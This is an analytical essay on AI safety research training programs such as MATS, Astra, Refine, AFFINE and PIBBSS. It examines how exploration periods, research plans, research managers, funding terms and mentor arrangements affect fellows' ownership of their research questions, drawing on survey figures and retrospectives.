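An exploration period lets fellows test several projects before they commit to one. In the autumn 2026 program, MATS gives fellows in Anthropic's stream about a week for this, and one biosecurity mentor lets a fellow try several projects in the first week if needed. One week of the ten-week program is long enough to discover that the data doesn't exist or that an experiment is too slow, but usually too short to learn whether the question was worth asking.

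Neel Nanda's stream in winter 2023–24 had a much longer trial. He accepted 30 people into a remote training phase of about a month, with lectures, reading groups, pair programming and sessions where they watched him do research. It ended with a two-week research sprint in pairs. Ten people advanced to the main program, mostly based on their sprint work, and the successful pairs continued with the same projects.

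The training phase gave people a cheap way to find out whether they liked the field. One trainee who wasn't selected said it helped him decide whether to pursue interpretability long term. But 24 trainees received $4,800 each, about $115,000 in total, and 15 others took part without a stipend. Trainees also competed for selection during the sprint, which gave them a reason to choose safe projects and probably favored those that could produce something impressive in two weeks. Successful pairs then spent ten more weeks on their projects.

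There is little evidence on whether exploration leads to better questions. A program could record each fellow's preferred project on the first day and again after the trial week, then have outside researchers rate both without knowing which came first. If fellows rarely switched projects, or switched to lower-rated ones, the week would be better spent on research.

### A research plan with a theory of change

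A theory of change explains how a piece of research would reduce the danger from AI. MATS fellows include one in the research plan they write halfway through the main program. In the winter 2023–24 cohort, ten alumni graded the plans, giving up to 20 points for the danger the project addressed, 40 for the theory of change and 40 for the planned activities and outputs. The median plan scored 76 out of 100.

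Writing a plan can show a fellow that a project has no convincing purpose. But it is late to find this out halfway through, particularly in a stream that assigns projects in the second week. By the halfway point, most fellows have a strong reason to defend what they are already doing. None of the three headings requires fellows to say what other questions they considered or what result would make them stop. In the version of the example where the project was assigned, the fellow could have earned full marks by explaining the mentor's reasons well.

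Fellows' ratings of their own theories of change rose by an average of 1.25 points out of 10 over the program, the smallest gain of the four skills in the survey. The plans seem to have done more to help fellows seek their own funding. MATS modeled the plans on applications to the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker that supports many independent researchers, and many fellows reused parts of them when they applied. At the start of the program, 69 percent of fellows felt unconfident or very unconfident about submitting a grant proposal, and by the end 82 percent felt confident. Of the 42 who applied to the fund to continue their work, 30 received money.

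The plan was only one possible cause, because MATS also ran workshops on grant applications, including one led by a grantmaker from the fund. A fellow with a good proposal can still take it to someone other than the mentor, which makes it easier to change direction.

### Research managers

MATS's research manager role grew out of a support service it had added in winter 2022–23. Fellows could book sessions with the service's staff to discuss planning, productivity or their careers, but the staff didn't usually meet the mentors. In autumn 2023, a staff member met each of Ethan Perez's fellows every week and asked how the project was going, what was holding it up, how much computing they needed, and whether they had feedback for Perez. The staff member then sent Perez a weekly report. Perez said these reports provided almost all the value of his individual check-ins with fellows, and MATS adopted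 the model for most of the winter cohort.

MATS asked fellows and mentors to estimate the effects:

| Estimate for the whole program | Median fellow | Median mentor |
|---|---|---|
| Extra work accomplished | 10 percent | 10 percent |
| Extra productive hours | 10 | 4 |
| Grant that would have been equally valuable | $1,000 | $3,000 |

These estimates are hard to reconcile. Ten hours is only 2.5 percent of a ten-week program at 40 hours a week, yet the median fellow reported accomplishing 10 percent more. Managers may have helped fellows choose better tasks rather than work longer, or fellows may have been guessing. The median fellow valued the meetings at less than the $1,200 weekly stipend. The averages were higher, at 14 percent, 21 hours and $1,711, so a minority of fellows benefited much more than the rest. MATS had no comparison group, and none of the questions measured fellows' control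 over their projects.

Managers could increase ownership by giving fellows someone to consult who has no stake in the mentor's agenda. One fellow said their manager gave them "a space to question what I was working on". Only 7 percent of fellows thought their mentor would probably have supported them better in the manager's role.

MATS planned to share information in the weekly report with the fellow's consent, and one mentor was glad to hear about small signs of dissatisfaction early enough to address them. But a fellow who privately thinks the mentor's question is a bad one may not want that reported. The older service was better suited to discussing such doubts, although its staff were less able to act on them. Managers may also lack the background to judge an alternative question. Of the mentors who worked with a manager, 40 percent suggested that the manager could use more research experience.

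### Grants and compute budgets

A fellow on a grant generally has more room to refuse a project than an employee does. In winter 2023–24, MATS fellows received their stipends as grants from a separate nonprofit, AI Safety Support, so no mentor was paying them. A grant is also less secure than a job. MATS had reduced the rate from $40 to $30 an hour, which made room for about 18 more fellows. Alumni of earlier programs had said they would have come for $13.50 an hour on average, and 35 percent would have come for nothing. But these alumni had all been able to attend, and MATS heard of one person who was put off applying by the lower stipend. Someone with children or debts may be unable to live on that stipend, even if the fellowship lets them choose their own question.

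The terms of a fellow's funding matter more for independence than whether it is called a grant or a salary. Money from a separate source gives a fellow less independence if the mentor still influences the next step. MATS's new Residency, by contrast, pays experienced researchers a salary with benefits and lets them pursue their own agendas.

A compute budget pays for processing time and for access to AI models. With a budget of their own, fellows can run an experiment their mentor considers a long shot, as long as nobody has to approve each expense. The sums have grown. MATS offered $12,000 for the twelve weeks of summer 2026, a little over $4,000 a month, and MATS raised this to $8,000 a month for the autumn. The Astra Fellowship, a five-month program in Berkeley, gives up to $15,000 a month to fellows doing experimental work, according to Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream*.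 (Constellation is the research center that runs it.)

Some questions, such as those that require training many models, can be studied only with a budget of this size. It may not help at all if a fellow works on theory or mostly needs to pay human reviewers. Neither program seems to have measured whether larger budgets lead fellows to choose different questions. Both could easily find out how much of the money pays for experiments proposed by the fellow rather than the mentor.

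### The extension phase

The 6- to 12-month extension, which about three quarters of MATS fellows receive, gives them the most time of all these features. MATS estimates that it makes up about 60 percent of the time fellows spend in the program, and expects them to work with "high autonomy" by then. The extension used to be shorter and, at least in its stated terms, more selective. MATS's *Program Overview* describes an earlier version that lasted about four months and was for people who showed promise as independent researchers.

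Admission to the extension depends partly on the mentor. In winter 2023–24, MATS considered the mentor's endorsement, the grade on the research plan, and whether the fellow had secured outside funding. When it reported the results, it had accepted 36 of 50 applicants and a few decisions were pending. By 2026 MATS was funding the extension itself and had replaced plan grades with a double-blind review of fellows' work from the main program. This reduces the mentor's influence, because reviewers who don't know whose work they're reading can't simply follow the mentor's opinion. But a fellow who wants to abandon the mentor's question still needs the mentor's endorsement.

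Autonomy during the extension can also mean either working with little supervision or choosing the research question. A fellow can work almost unsupervised for six months and still be answering the mentor's question. For summer 2026, MATS described the extension as a chance to continue the collaboration with a mentor.

### What MATS and Astra mean by ownership

Constellation launched Astra in late 2023 as a program of about three months for around 20 people. When a commenter on the announcement asked why an applicant might prefer Astra or MATS over the other, Ryan Kidd replied that MATS emphasized training future research leads and was more like an accelerated PhD than a traditional internship. He said MATS offered fellows significant opportunities to own their projects, though the extent "varies between mentors".

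That qualification weakens the contrast considerably. Perez, Buck Shlegeris, Evan Hubinger and Owain Evans mentored in both programs that winter, and a mentor who liked to assign projects presumably did so in both. A second reply to the question named the advisors and the location as the main differences. Kidd also had an interest in attracting applicants to MATS, though he was fair to Astra and recommended it to people interested mainly in AI governance, AI ethics or big-picture questions about how AI will develop. The clearest advantages he named for ownership were MATS's research strategy workshops and four-month extension.

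By 2026 the two programs had become more similar. Both offer weekly research management and an early period in which fellow and mentor settle on a project. In Astra's empirical stream, host organizations pitch projects and fellows work with their mentors to choose one. In the call for applications, Constellation asks for people who take "ownership of ambiguous problems". This describes a quality it wants in applicants and doesn't promise them control over the research question.

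Constellation wrote in its announcement of Astra's strategy and governance stream that the field needs more people who can "own problems end-to-end". This means seeing a problem through from diagnosis to a policy, organization or other practical result. It is a demanding responsibility, and a person can take it on for a problem somebody else identified. Constellation doesn't expect every fellow to start something new and thinks many will use these skills in existing organizations.

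Astra also has a route without a mentor. According to Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Strategy and Governance Stream*, most fellows will work on topics related to a mentor's priorities, while a small number will independently research a topic that Constellation thinks is exceptionally important. The bar is high, and Constellation considers people if they already have several years of full-time experience in the field.

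Some Astra fellows have produced work of their own while working with a mentor. During the first cohort, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean began a scenario of AI development with Daniel Kokotajlo that became *AI 2027*. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* says they later co-founded the AI Futures Project. A later fellow, Joe Kwon, wrote a research agenda on AI systems that are secretly loyal to someone. Constellation chose to advertise these successes, so they show what can happen in a mentored program, but not how often.

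### The MATS Residency

The Residency had not started by early October 2026, so there are no results yet. Applications for the first intake were open until October 31, and MATS planned to make offers by the end of the year and bring in the first residents in early 2027.

*A home for long-horizon AI safety research that reduces catastrophic risk* describes a MATS program that, on paper, lets residents make nearly all of the decisions. It offers up to 30 people a year between 6 and 24 months to pursue their own agendas, with salaries of $155,000 to $285,000 and no preset limit on compute. Advisors are "a resource, not a line of oversight". Residents decide when to ask for advice, apart from progress reviews, typically every 12 weeks. Feedback from these reviews informs how much support a resident receives next, so MATS keeps some influence over the budget even if it never tells anyone what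 to study.

MATS's *Bridge, Anchor, and Incubation* describes the Bridge track as a way into AI safety for experts from other fields, Anchor as a staff position for independent researchers, and Incubation as a place to found new agendas. Applicants to Incubation must submit a 90-day plan that says what evidence would make them revise, pause or stop the project. The fellow in the owned version did the same on a smaller scale. Ordinary fellows could state such conditions in their research plans with almost no effort, which would let them drop a failing project without having to win an argument with their mentor mid-project.

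### Whether early ownership wastes time

A beginner who chooses their own research question may spend months on a bad one, and the mentor loses time as well. In winter 2023–24, the median fellow communicated with their mentor for two hours a week, and 95 percent of mentors said taking on another fellow would have slowed their own projects.

MATS's experience gives this objection some support. The number of fellows who saw their publication record as an obstacle to a career rose during the summer 2023 program and fell during the winter program that followed. MATS thought the winter fellows had probably focused more deliberately on publishable projects, "instead of pivoting repeatedly or working on unpublishable work". The two cohorts differed in other ways, and an unpublished project may still have been a good one. Still, repeatedly changing direction does seem to hurt fellows' publication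 records.

Several fellows' comments also suggest that they needed a mentor's involvement as well as freedom. One had a mentor who knew the project only at a high level, and called this "great for intellectual freedom and exploration", but would have liked more involvement. Another felt "mostly on my own" with an open-ended direction. A third was sure that their research would have been much less valuable without their mentor's advice about directions. A fellow with a new question probably needs more of a mentor's time than one with an assigned question, because nobody has yet found the new question's obvious flaws.

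Mentors may gain less from keeping control than they expect. Far fewer mentors said the winter program had advanced their own agenda than had hoped it would. MATS attributed this mainly to first-time mentors expecting too much from ten weeks. If an assigned project often does little for the mentor's agenda, the mentor gives up less than it appears by letting a fellow try something else.

The loss also depends on how long the fellow stays. Three weeks on a question that fails is a quarter of a twelve-week program, but only about 8 percent of the 38 weeks a fellow has with a six-month extension. Fellows have to choose a question before they know whether they will get the extension, and reviewers judge them on work from the first twelve weeks. MATS could reduce this pressure by telling reviewers to give full credit for a well-argued decision to abandon a project.

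Ownership can also grow in stages, as MATS says it does in its program. It makes sense for mentors to hand over first the decisions whose results fellows see soonest. Fellows learn within days whether a method works, so they can choose methods from the start. Deciding when to stop takes a few weeks of experience with the project. Choosing a question takes longest to learn, so fellows could do it at the start of the extension, while a mentor is still available to criticize the choice. Refine and AFFINE skipped these stages by giving fellows full freedom of topic from the first day, though in different forms.

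Mentors' ratings suggest that many fellows would be nearly ready by then. On MATS's scale for research taste, 8 out of 10 means someone can typically find and pursue fruitful directions independently. Halfway through the winter program, mentors gave their fellows an average of 7.2. Mentors may rate generously. They also mostly saw these fellows work within one agenda, so the rating better indicates whether a fellow can choose the next question in that agenda than whether they can start a new one.

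Under the staged approach, fellows may never reach the last stage, because a fellow busy with a half-finished paper has no set time to ask what else might be worth doing. A program could set that time by requiring every fellow to submit a new proposal at the start of the extension. Fellows could still choose to continue the mentor's project, provided they compared it with at least two other questions.

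## Programs without assigned projects: Refine and AFFINE

Participants in Refine and AFFINE could choose their own topics from the first day. Refine took five people for three months in 2022, and AFFINE took thirty for one month in 2026. The organizers of both thought that learning the field from a single mentor limits the ideas a newcomer is likely to have. They disagreed about output. Refine's participants published their ideas as they went, while AFFINE's didn't have to produce anything.

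### The case for Refine

Adam Shimi ran Refine at Conjecture, an AI safety company in London. He wanted more people to do conceptual research, which uses mostly argument and mathematics to study what the alignment problem consists of and what a solution could look like. When he announced Refine, he wrote that no other program was dedicated to creating independent conceptual researchers and helping them build original agendas. AI Safety Camp and MATS already existed, but he regarded both as apprenticeships in established lines of work.

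He was nearly right. The Future of Humanity Institute's research scholars had worked on their own questions, but alignment was only one of their subjects, and the institute could no longer hire.

Shimi wanted variety partly because he thought none of the existing approaches would completely solve alignment. He also drew on the history of science, including the study of electrolysis and of atoms in chemistry. In his reading, difficult discoveries tend to come from many people trying different approaches, most of them partly wrong, rather than from one genius. He called these attempts "productive mistakes" and thought the field should make more of them.

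Conjecture described three obstacles to this. People who learn the field from a mentor absorb the mentor's assumptions about what the problem is and struggle to see it in a very different way. Others hold back because they believe they must first read the whole literature, master mathematics and philosophy, or learn machine learning. People who start alone get almost no feedback, because even established researchers receive little on the Alignment Forum and newcomers usually don't know anyone to ask.

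Mentors can provide feedback that researchers would otherwise lack, but Shimi thought they also narrowed people's thinking. His solution was a "generalist mentor" who could see the strengths and flaws of almost any approach without promoting one. Shimi was the only generalist mentor for the first cohort.

### Twelve weeks of ideas

When choosing participants, Shimi looked first for people who were "relentlessly resourceful", a phrase Paul Graham had used for startup founders. He meant people who keep approaching a hard question from new angles and tolerate confusion without rushing to formalize the problem. He looked next for access to unusual ideas, and only then for an understanding of alignment, because experience in the field can help someone generate ideas but can also limit what seems sensible to them. One reader of the announcement warned that such people are rare and that many are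 already in profitable careers by the time they graduate.

Shimi chose Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, Chin Ze Shen, Tamsin Leake, Linda Linsefors and Paul Bricman. Four came from continental Europe and one from Southeast Asia. Two already knew the field well, two had thought about alignment a lot on their own, and one was fairly new to it. The Long-Term Future Fund paid for the program, which covered travel and housing and offered a stipend of about $3,000 a month after tax. Participants did not have to work on Conjecture's research.

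Shimi first planned for participants to spend a month on models of the alignment problem and about two months generating and testing ideas. By July 2022 he had shortened the first part to two weeks and extended the second to ten. Before starting, participants would read five posts with different views of alignment, by Paul Christiano, Evan Hubinger and three others. They would then spend a week on how sciences make progress and a week on what researchers know about alignment and how they could know it.

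Participants spent the remaining ten weeks repeating a cycle. A participant developed an idea and discussed it with Shimi, who looked for its assumptions, interesting parts and flaws. They then declared the idea open or closed. Suppose a participant proposes that AI systems should write out their reasoning in English so that people can check it. Discussion reveals that the proposal assumes the written reasoning determines what the system does. If the participant sees no way to test or guarantee this, the idea is closed, and they write up what they learned and start on another. If they think of a way to detect reasoning that doesn't affect the answer, the idea stays open and they work on that next.

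This resembles the practice in research taste that a good mentor gives, except that the participant supplies every question. It also produces a record of failed ideas, which is useful to other people who have the same ideas. Shimi hoped each participant would finish with a "research bet", an idea promising enough to deserve funding and another six months of work.

Shimi worried that constant evaluation would make participants anxious, so he decided to judge them at selection and again after the program, but to concentrate on helping them in between. Five established researchers, including Hubinger and Vanessa Kosoy, promised to look at the work of at least a few participants and say whether they found it exciting.

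### What the five participants achieved

In Conjecture's retrospective, written a few weeks after the program ended, Shimi reported each participant's outcome without giving names. Two were pursuing their own research bets, but these were not radically different from established approaches. One was still developing a bet. One had found a neglected opportunity in field-building (helping the field grow rather than doing research in it). The fifth felt they needed to learn more before working directly on alignment. Judging the program only by its original aim, Shimi scored it 0 out of 5.

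The result looks better judged by the more modest aim in his announcement. Two people had a bet they wanted to continue with, and a third might have found one soon. Two out of five would be a good result for a three-month program, though it doesn't show whether those bets deserved funding.

Shimi also reported that several alignment researchers told him the participants had a deep understanding of the problem by the end, though he acknowledged that some had already been working in the field and that he had also received negative feedback. According to Shimi, all the participants met many researchers and became more productive, some at writing and others at working through ideas. All five said they would highly recommend Refine and that it had been more useful than what they would otherwise have done. Shimi expected most, if not all, of them to make relevant contributions to the field.

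The participants also published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum. AI Alignment Forum's *Refine*, a list of posts connected with the program, includes a proposal by Bricman for tying an AI system's internal representations to human ones and a post by Chin about treating AI safety as an engineering safety problem. Chin also wrote "I missed the crux of the alignment problem the whole time", and Gietelink Oldenziel contributed "All the posts I will never write". Five posts per person in three months is a respectable pace, but the number of posts doesn't show whether any of them could support an agenda.

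The score also dates from very soon after the program. Linsefors has since mentored at AFFINE, and she told its funders that she had experience running AI Safety Camp and other events. This work is useful to the field, though it isn't a research agenda. A fairer score would cover everything the five have published since 2022 and come from researchers who had no part in Refine.

### Why Shimi thought it failed, and his doubts about the goal

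Shimi blamed recruitment first. He had advertised on websites and chat groups for effective altruists and rationalists, two communities where interest in AI risk is common, and the applicants were alike in many ways. He thought advertising there gave him no chance of finding a linguist or a sociologist. PIBBSS, whose group was more varied, also had trouble recruiting from the social sciences.

He also thought he should have selected more strictly for four traits: wanting to start on conceptual alignment immediately, coping with the emotional and material difficulties of independent research, generating ideas, and making mistakes and learning from them. Most participants did well on these overall, but each needed to improve on at least one. Requiring all four is demanding. If, for example, 60 percent of otherwise suitable applicants had each trait and the traits were independent, only 13 percent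 would have all four.

His third criticism was of his own teaching. He had spent most of the discussions on feedback and two of his own ideas about alignment. In hindsight, he would have begun with a broad tour of existing research, more structured exercises, and an effort to find as many flaws as possible in participants' models of the problem. He thought his later feedback would have been far more effective if participants had understood the problem better at the start, because he would have spent less time translating their ideas into a form relevant to alignment.

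This last criticism makes it harder to tell whether Refine tested its premise. Shimi wanted to avoid passing on one person's assumptions, but all five participants learned from the same generalist mentor, who mostly taught them his own ideas. His proposed tour of the field might have helped by showing them views other than his, but it would also have taken time in an already short program.

By the time he wrote the retrospective, Shimi had no plans for another cohort and doubted that the program's goal was right. He argued that creating researchers who might find new directions leaves the hardest question, what needs to be done to solve alignment, to the next generation. This could make sense if there were more time, or for someone with no ideas of their own. But Shimi had a research plan, which he considered far more neglected than field-building, and he thought he was worse at field-building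 than most people who did it.

This was a good reason for Shimi to stop, but a weaker reason for others not to try. Someone who is good at running programs and has no research plan could accept his argument and still start a second Refine. Shimi pointed out that MATS was unlikely to reach people with very different backgrounds, though he thought PIBBSS might. He was also less frustrated than when he conceived Refine, because people outside America now had programs they could attend in person, and some of these gave significant time to conceptual alignment.

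In a 2024 discussion of MATS's report on talent needs, a commenter who had talked with Shimi about Refine considered it more of a success than he did. They expected very few participants to find genuinely new directions even if the organizers did everything right, and thought variations on existing approaches would be the most common kind of success. They also thought three months was clearly too short, but that a longer program would need someone very capable to run it, because participants would be giving up more of their time.

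Another suggestion from that discussion was to ask established researchers whether participants seemed well on the way to developing promising directions. This would give an answer sooner than waiting for finished agendas, but experts are least reliable when judging ideas unlike anything they already value. One person thought new conceptual directions take about ten times as long to develop as Refine had allowed, or about two and a half years. Ryan Kidd of MATS, who could recommend grants through the funding website Manifund, said he would consider a proposal to revive Refine or start something similar.

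### How little five people can prove

Suppose one in ten people who go through a program like Refine would later start a radically different agenda. If their outcomes are independent, there is a 59 percent chance (0.9^5) that none of the five participants would.

| True success rate | Chance of no successes among 5 people | Chance of no successes among 30 people |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 90 percent | 55 percent |
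| 10 percent | 59 percent | 4 percent |
| 20 percent | 33 percent | 0.1 percent |
| 50 percent | 3 percent | Practically zero |

A score of zero is therefore strong evidence only against very high success rates. By the usual 5 percent standard, it would rule out rates above about 45 percent, which hardly anyone would have expected. If the true rate were one in ten, Shimi would have needed 29 participants, or six cohorts of about the same size, for a 95 percent chance of at least one success.

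If one in ten participants produced a new research agenda, that would be a very high rate for a three-month program. Ten cohorts of five would yield five new agendas, in a field where Shimi could name the conceptual researchers he admired in one sentence.

The result also can't show that Refine did worse than mentor-led programs. When someone asked Shimi for comparable statistics on MATS and similar programs, he didn't know of any. Kidd's guess about MATS alumni could mean that about 8 percent of them are Connectors. At that rate, a random group of five would include no Connectors 66 percent of the time, and it is probably easier to qualify as a Connector than to have a radically different agenda.

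The five participants' outcomes are even weaker evidence than the table suggests because they weren't independent, so Refine was closer to one trial of one version of the format than to five trials of giving people freedom. Shimi recruited, selected and taught all five. If the teaching was at fault, it could have held back the whole cohort, and a sixth or seventh participant would have added little information.

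### AFFINE's plan

AFFINE's organizers were more cautious about what it could achieve, and did not expect promising new research during the program. They wanted more people who could think about the alignment problem in depth, explain it to governments, and start sensible organizations. The lead organizer, Mateusz Bagiński, works on agent foundations and was a PIBBSS fellow in 2024. AFFINE's *One Month to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment* (2026) asked for $179,520 to bring about 35 people to a chateau in the Czech countryside, or about $5,100 per person.

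The organizers planned the seminar as the first month of a yearlong program. About ten participants would then receive grants for an 11-month fellowship, living near one another while they continued learning and began research. The organizers estimated that the seminar alone would provide 44 percent of the full plan's value, and that adding a minimal version of the fellowship would raise this to 70 percent. By February 2026 a private funder had covered the seminar, but the organizers were still looking for money for the rest.

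Commenters on the proposal disagreed about this longer period. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who had worked on alignment at MIRI for about seven years, strongly recommended funding it because he thought learning to approach the real problem probably takes several years. He warned that much of what people learned in a month could go to waste without support afterwards. Paul Rapoport, who had been part of MATS and PIBBSS, supported the seminar but thought a year might be overambitious and could burn people out unless the organizers ran it very carefully.

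Johannes Mayer, later an AFFINE mentor, was more critical. He thought the organizers had no model of how to make people good at alignment research. In his own attempts to teach it, the main difficulty had been getting people to seriously try. They switched to an easier problem or studied linear algebra, which is hard but has a clear path. He thought a month of intensive study could let people avoid the problem in the same way. Bagiński replied that the organizers knew about this danger and would also try to teach research skills, though he didn't expect most people to acquire them. He said learning what others had tried would still help participants avoid approaches that predictably fail.

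Richard Ngo, another future mentor, questioned the selection criteria. AFFINE wanted people who had strong technical skills, were concerned about human extinction, and worked well in a team, but it didn't require any knowledge of AI safety. Ngo thought that selecting for team players could exclude some of the most interesting candidates, and that a sense of duty to save the world could make people worse at open-ended theory. He cared more about participants finding alignment interesting than about them learning that it was hard. An organizer with the username plex answered that they mainly wanted to exclude people who were recklessly disruptive or too sure of themselves to learn, and would welcome an odd genius. But plex thought that nearly everyone needed to take the danger seriously for the seminar to work.

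The seminar ran from April 28 to May 28, 2026. AFFINE covered food and accommodation for those who attended in person. In *Applications open for the Online wing of the AFFINE Superintelligence Alignment Seminar*, Bagiński and Roberts invited others to join remotely because so many people had applied. Lack of interest was evidently not the main constraint on programs without assigned projects, though free accommodation in a chateau may have increased the number of applications.

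### Learning from other participants

AFFINE's organizers thought the usual mentor-mentee relationship could not scale because there were too few truly good mentors. They also thought it discouraged the initiative they wanted from people who would set research directions.

The shortage of mentors doesn't fully explain their design. In its retrospective, AFFINE thanked 19 mentors for a seminar of 30 participants, a generous ratio even though some mentors took part only briefly. A visitor who gives a talk makes a much smaller commitment than a MATS mentor, so AFFINE may not have been able to offer everyone a mentor for months. But for a one-month seminar, the concern about initiative was probably the more important reason.

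Participants learned mostly from each other. An app collected reading material on each topic and let people list the topics they were able and willing to explain. Someone who wanted to understand geometric rationality, an alternative to standard theories of how a rational agent should choose, could find a volunteer in the app and arrange a session for the next day. The organizers believed that explaining an idea forces people to reorganize their understanding of it, so the teacher could gain as much as the learner.

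This method also saves mentors' time. Suppose a mentor spends an hour explaining a topic to three participants. Each of them explains it to three more, and each of those nine explains it to another two. All thirty have then heard the explanation. But if one of the first three misunderstood it, ten of the thirty may have learned the same mistake, unless somebody noticed. Having mentors in the building makes such mistakes easier to catch.

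MATS alumni also valued learning from their peers, whom they credited slightly more often than their mentors in the 2024 survey. But they had both peers and mentors, and may have learned different things from each. Peers can often explain a known result as well as an expert can, but they are less likely to know that someone tried a promising idea five years ago and why it failed.

The organizers had to change their plan to make peer teaching work. They originally wanted participants to settle into stable groups of three to five in the second week. Linsefors, who had endorsed an earlier version after a call with plex, thought stable groups were a mistake. plex also preferred looser groups because the seminar was mainly meant to spread existing knowledge. For that purpose, people who have just learned something should meet others they can teach, whereas a small, stable team is better for advancing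 one project.

A month spent exchanging existing ideas can prepare someone to find a new one, particularly if the ideas come from people with different views. But peer teaching alone doesn't show them how to originate an agenda. AFFINE left most of that work to the fellowship that was supposed to follow.

### A month without required output

Participants found it hard to believe that nobody would judge them on output. The organizers reported that when they told people this, people tried to work out what the organizers secretly wanted and do that instead. Benson-Tilsen had anticipated a version of this problem in his comments. He feared that the planned sessions where participants would present what they had learned would pressure them to have something impressive to show. He suggested giving full credit to someone who had spent weeks on one basic question and could explain why the obvious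 answers were unsatisfying.

One attendee recalled that halfway through the month, the organizers called a mandatory session to tell everyone to stop because they were focusing far too much on visible output. The attendee had never heard of another event doing this and was very impressed. The organizers eventually told participants directly that they were there for ambitious theory, not for anything they could make significant progress on in a month.

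A MATS mentor can tell a fellow to think without worrying about producing a paper, but the fellow still needs a job or a grant afterwards. AFFINE's participants had much less reason to worry, at least during the month, and they still looked for a way to be graded. A mentor who wants a fellow to explore may need to say so more than once and make sure that the fellow's extension and reference don't depend on a paper.

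The organizers believed that participants eventually thought more freely, citing how many whiteboards people filled and refilled when they could have been writing or reading papers. Full whiteboards suggest lively discussion, but people also fill them when explaining textbook material or repeating the same arguments. A list of the questions each participant was considering at the start, middle and end of the program would be better evidence. Outside readers could use it to judge whether the later questions were more original or just closer to the mentors' interests.

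### High ratings and what the organizers would change

One month after the AFFINE seminar, participants rated how strongly they would recommend it at 9.1 out of 10 on average. They rated its effect on their understanding of alignment at 8.6, its long-term effect on their productivity at 8, and its effect on their mental state at 8.1. They were still in contact with an average of 7.3 people from the seminar and had followed through on most of the plans they made there.

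These are self-reports, and a month is too soon to know much about long-term effects on productivity. The retrospective doesn't give the number of people who answered. The organizers said the numbers "don't matter", though they also called them really good. The figure for continuing contact is the most concrete, and it suggests that the seminar helped people find others to work with.

Refine shows why a high recommendation score is weak evidence that a program produces new research agendas. All five participants said they would highly recommend it, but Shimi scored it at zero on its main goal. People can value a program for the friends, the time to think or the new ideas, even if they never start a line of research.

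Some of AFFINE's participants didn't want to be researchers and instead worked, or hoped to work, in governance or public communication. The organizers at first considered this a flaw in a theory seminar, but changed their minds when these participants reported that the seminar had been much more useful to them than events about governance. Including them fits the original aim of training people to explain alignment to governments, but any count of new research agendas per participant should exclude them.

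The organizers said they had "messed up a bunch". They wanted any future seminar to have a clearer mission from the beginning and a curriculum that starts with the hardest problems and the obvious gaps in current theories. They also planned workshops on research skills, a better way to match people who want to learn something with people who can teach it, and fewer scheduled activities. Shimi had likewise concluded that he should have started his teaching with the weaknesses of existing models.

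They also wanted to give each participant a specific mentor to go to for open-ended guidance. This is a small step back toward the relationship they had criticized. The mentor wouldn't assign a project, so participants would still choose their own questions, but the mentor would know their thinking well enough to notice when they were stuck or avoiding the hard part. The Future of Humanity Institute had a similar arrangement for its research scholars, who saw an adviser every two weeks.

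### A second seminar and the unfinished fellowship

In the retrospective, the organizers said they were planning another seminar as early as the end of 2026. They also hoped to run a fellowship for longer periods of deep thinking, and possibly a research retreat. They expect the ability to find the right questions to become more valuable as AI systems get better at answering well-specified ones.

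A second seminar of the same size would bring the total to sixty participants. If one in twenty would eventually start a new agenda, the chance of seeing none would be about 21 percent among thirty participants and 5 percent among sixty, so finding none among sixty would be informative. This would work only if someone decided in advance what counts as a new agenda and followed the participants for several years. The organizers could begin with the first thirty now, while most of them are still in touch.

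A month after the seminar, the fellowship was still only a plan, but it would be a more direct test. After a month of learning what other people had tried, a participant who returned with a question from the seminar would have 11 months to pursue it, nearly four times as long as Refine allowed. The original plan had places for about ten people. Even if each had a one in ten chance of producing a new agenda, there would be a 35 percent chance that the first group produced none.

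## Mixed designs: PIBBSS and AI Safety Camp

PIBBSS and AI Safety Camp fall between MATS, where most fellows start from a mentor's question, and AFFINE, where participants started without one. PIBBSS recruits researchers who already know another field well and pairs them with alignment mentors, hoping they will bring ideas the mentors don't have. AI Safety Camp forms small teams of newcomers around projects, and at its first camp the newcomers proposed the projects themselves.

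### Recruiting from other disciplines

Nora Ammann and a colleague who goes by TJ founded PIBBSS in 2021. The name stands for Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems, and the organization is now called Principles of Intelligence. Its founders reasoned that biologists, neuroscientists, economists and philosophers have long studied intelligent behavior and that some of what they know should help make AI safe.

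PIBBSS looks for experience in distant fields, which lowers an applicant's score at MATS. The first PIBBSS fellowship, in 2022, had 121 applicants. About 60 went on to a work task, about 40 had interviews, and 20 took part. According to PIBBSS's retrospective, the 20 included about five philosophers, four brain or cognitive scientists, four people from physics and the study of complex systems, and three biologists. Six of the 20 knew almost nothing about AI risk beforehand, and another ten had heard of it but had never followed the technical discussion.

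The organizers had been unsure whether strong researchers from such fields would apply, and were pleased with the result. But they recruited poorly in the theoretical social sciences, such as legal and political theory, institutional economics and analytical sociology. Refine had also failed to reach social scientists. A year later, PIBBSS again reported more success with neuroscience, evolutionary theory and the mathematics of dynamical systems than with fields that study societies. A neuroscientist can easily see a resemblance between brains and artificial neural networks, while it may never occur to a political theorist that alignment is relevant to their work.

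The fellowship lasts about three months and has paid $3,000 a month. Most of the first fellows were new to AI risk, so they spent six weeks in a reading group on it before the fellowship began. Those with little research experience still struggled, and PIBBSS became more reluctant to accept people without graduate-level experience. The average fellow in 2023 had about three more years of research experience than the average fellow in 2022.

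### Choosing a topic with a mentor

Applicants to PIBBSS don't need a project. For a fellowship of about 20 people in Cape Town, due to start in November 2026, PIBBSS (2026) planned to use the interviews to discuss each applicant's interests, develop a proposal and find a suitable mentor. Fellows therefore help frame their research question before the program starts. Those with a doctorate in another subject also have more say in the research than most newcomers, because a mentor can't easily dictate the steps of an argument in a field the mentor doesn't know.

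Mentors still affect what fellows study. In 2022 the organizers mapped six research areas based on the mentors' stated interests. Some projects that year mainly informed the mentor's own research and were never likely to become public papers.

In 2023 one PIBBSS mentor began with only a "general excitement" about the overlap between neuroscience and interpretability. The fellow turned this into several project ideas, then chose one of the best and carried it out. In their meetings, the fellow mostly described the week's findings while the mentor offered encouragement, resources and introductions. This account comes from a testimonial that PIBBSS chose to publish, so it may not be typical, but it is a good example of a mentor advising without assigning anything.

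A handful of PIBBSS's 18 fellows in 2023 had no mentor. PIBBSS allowed this if it was excited about a fellow's proposed direction and had enough evidence that the fellow could work independently. It thought the arrangement worked well and could ease the shortage of mentors, though it didn't report these fellows' results separately.

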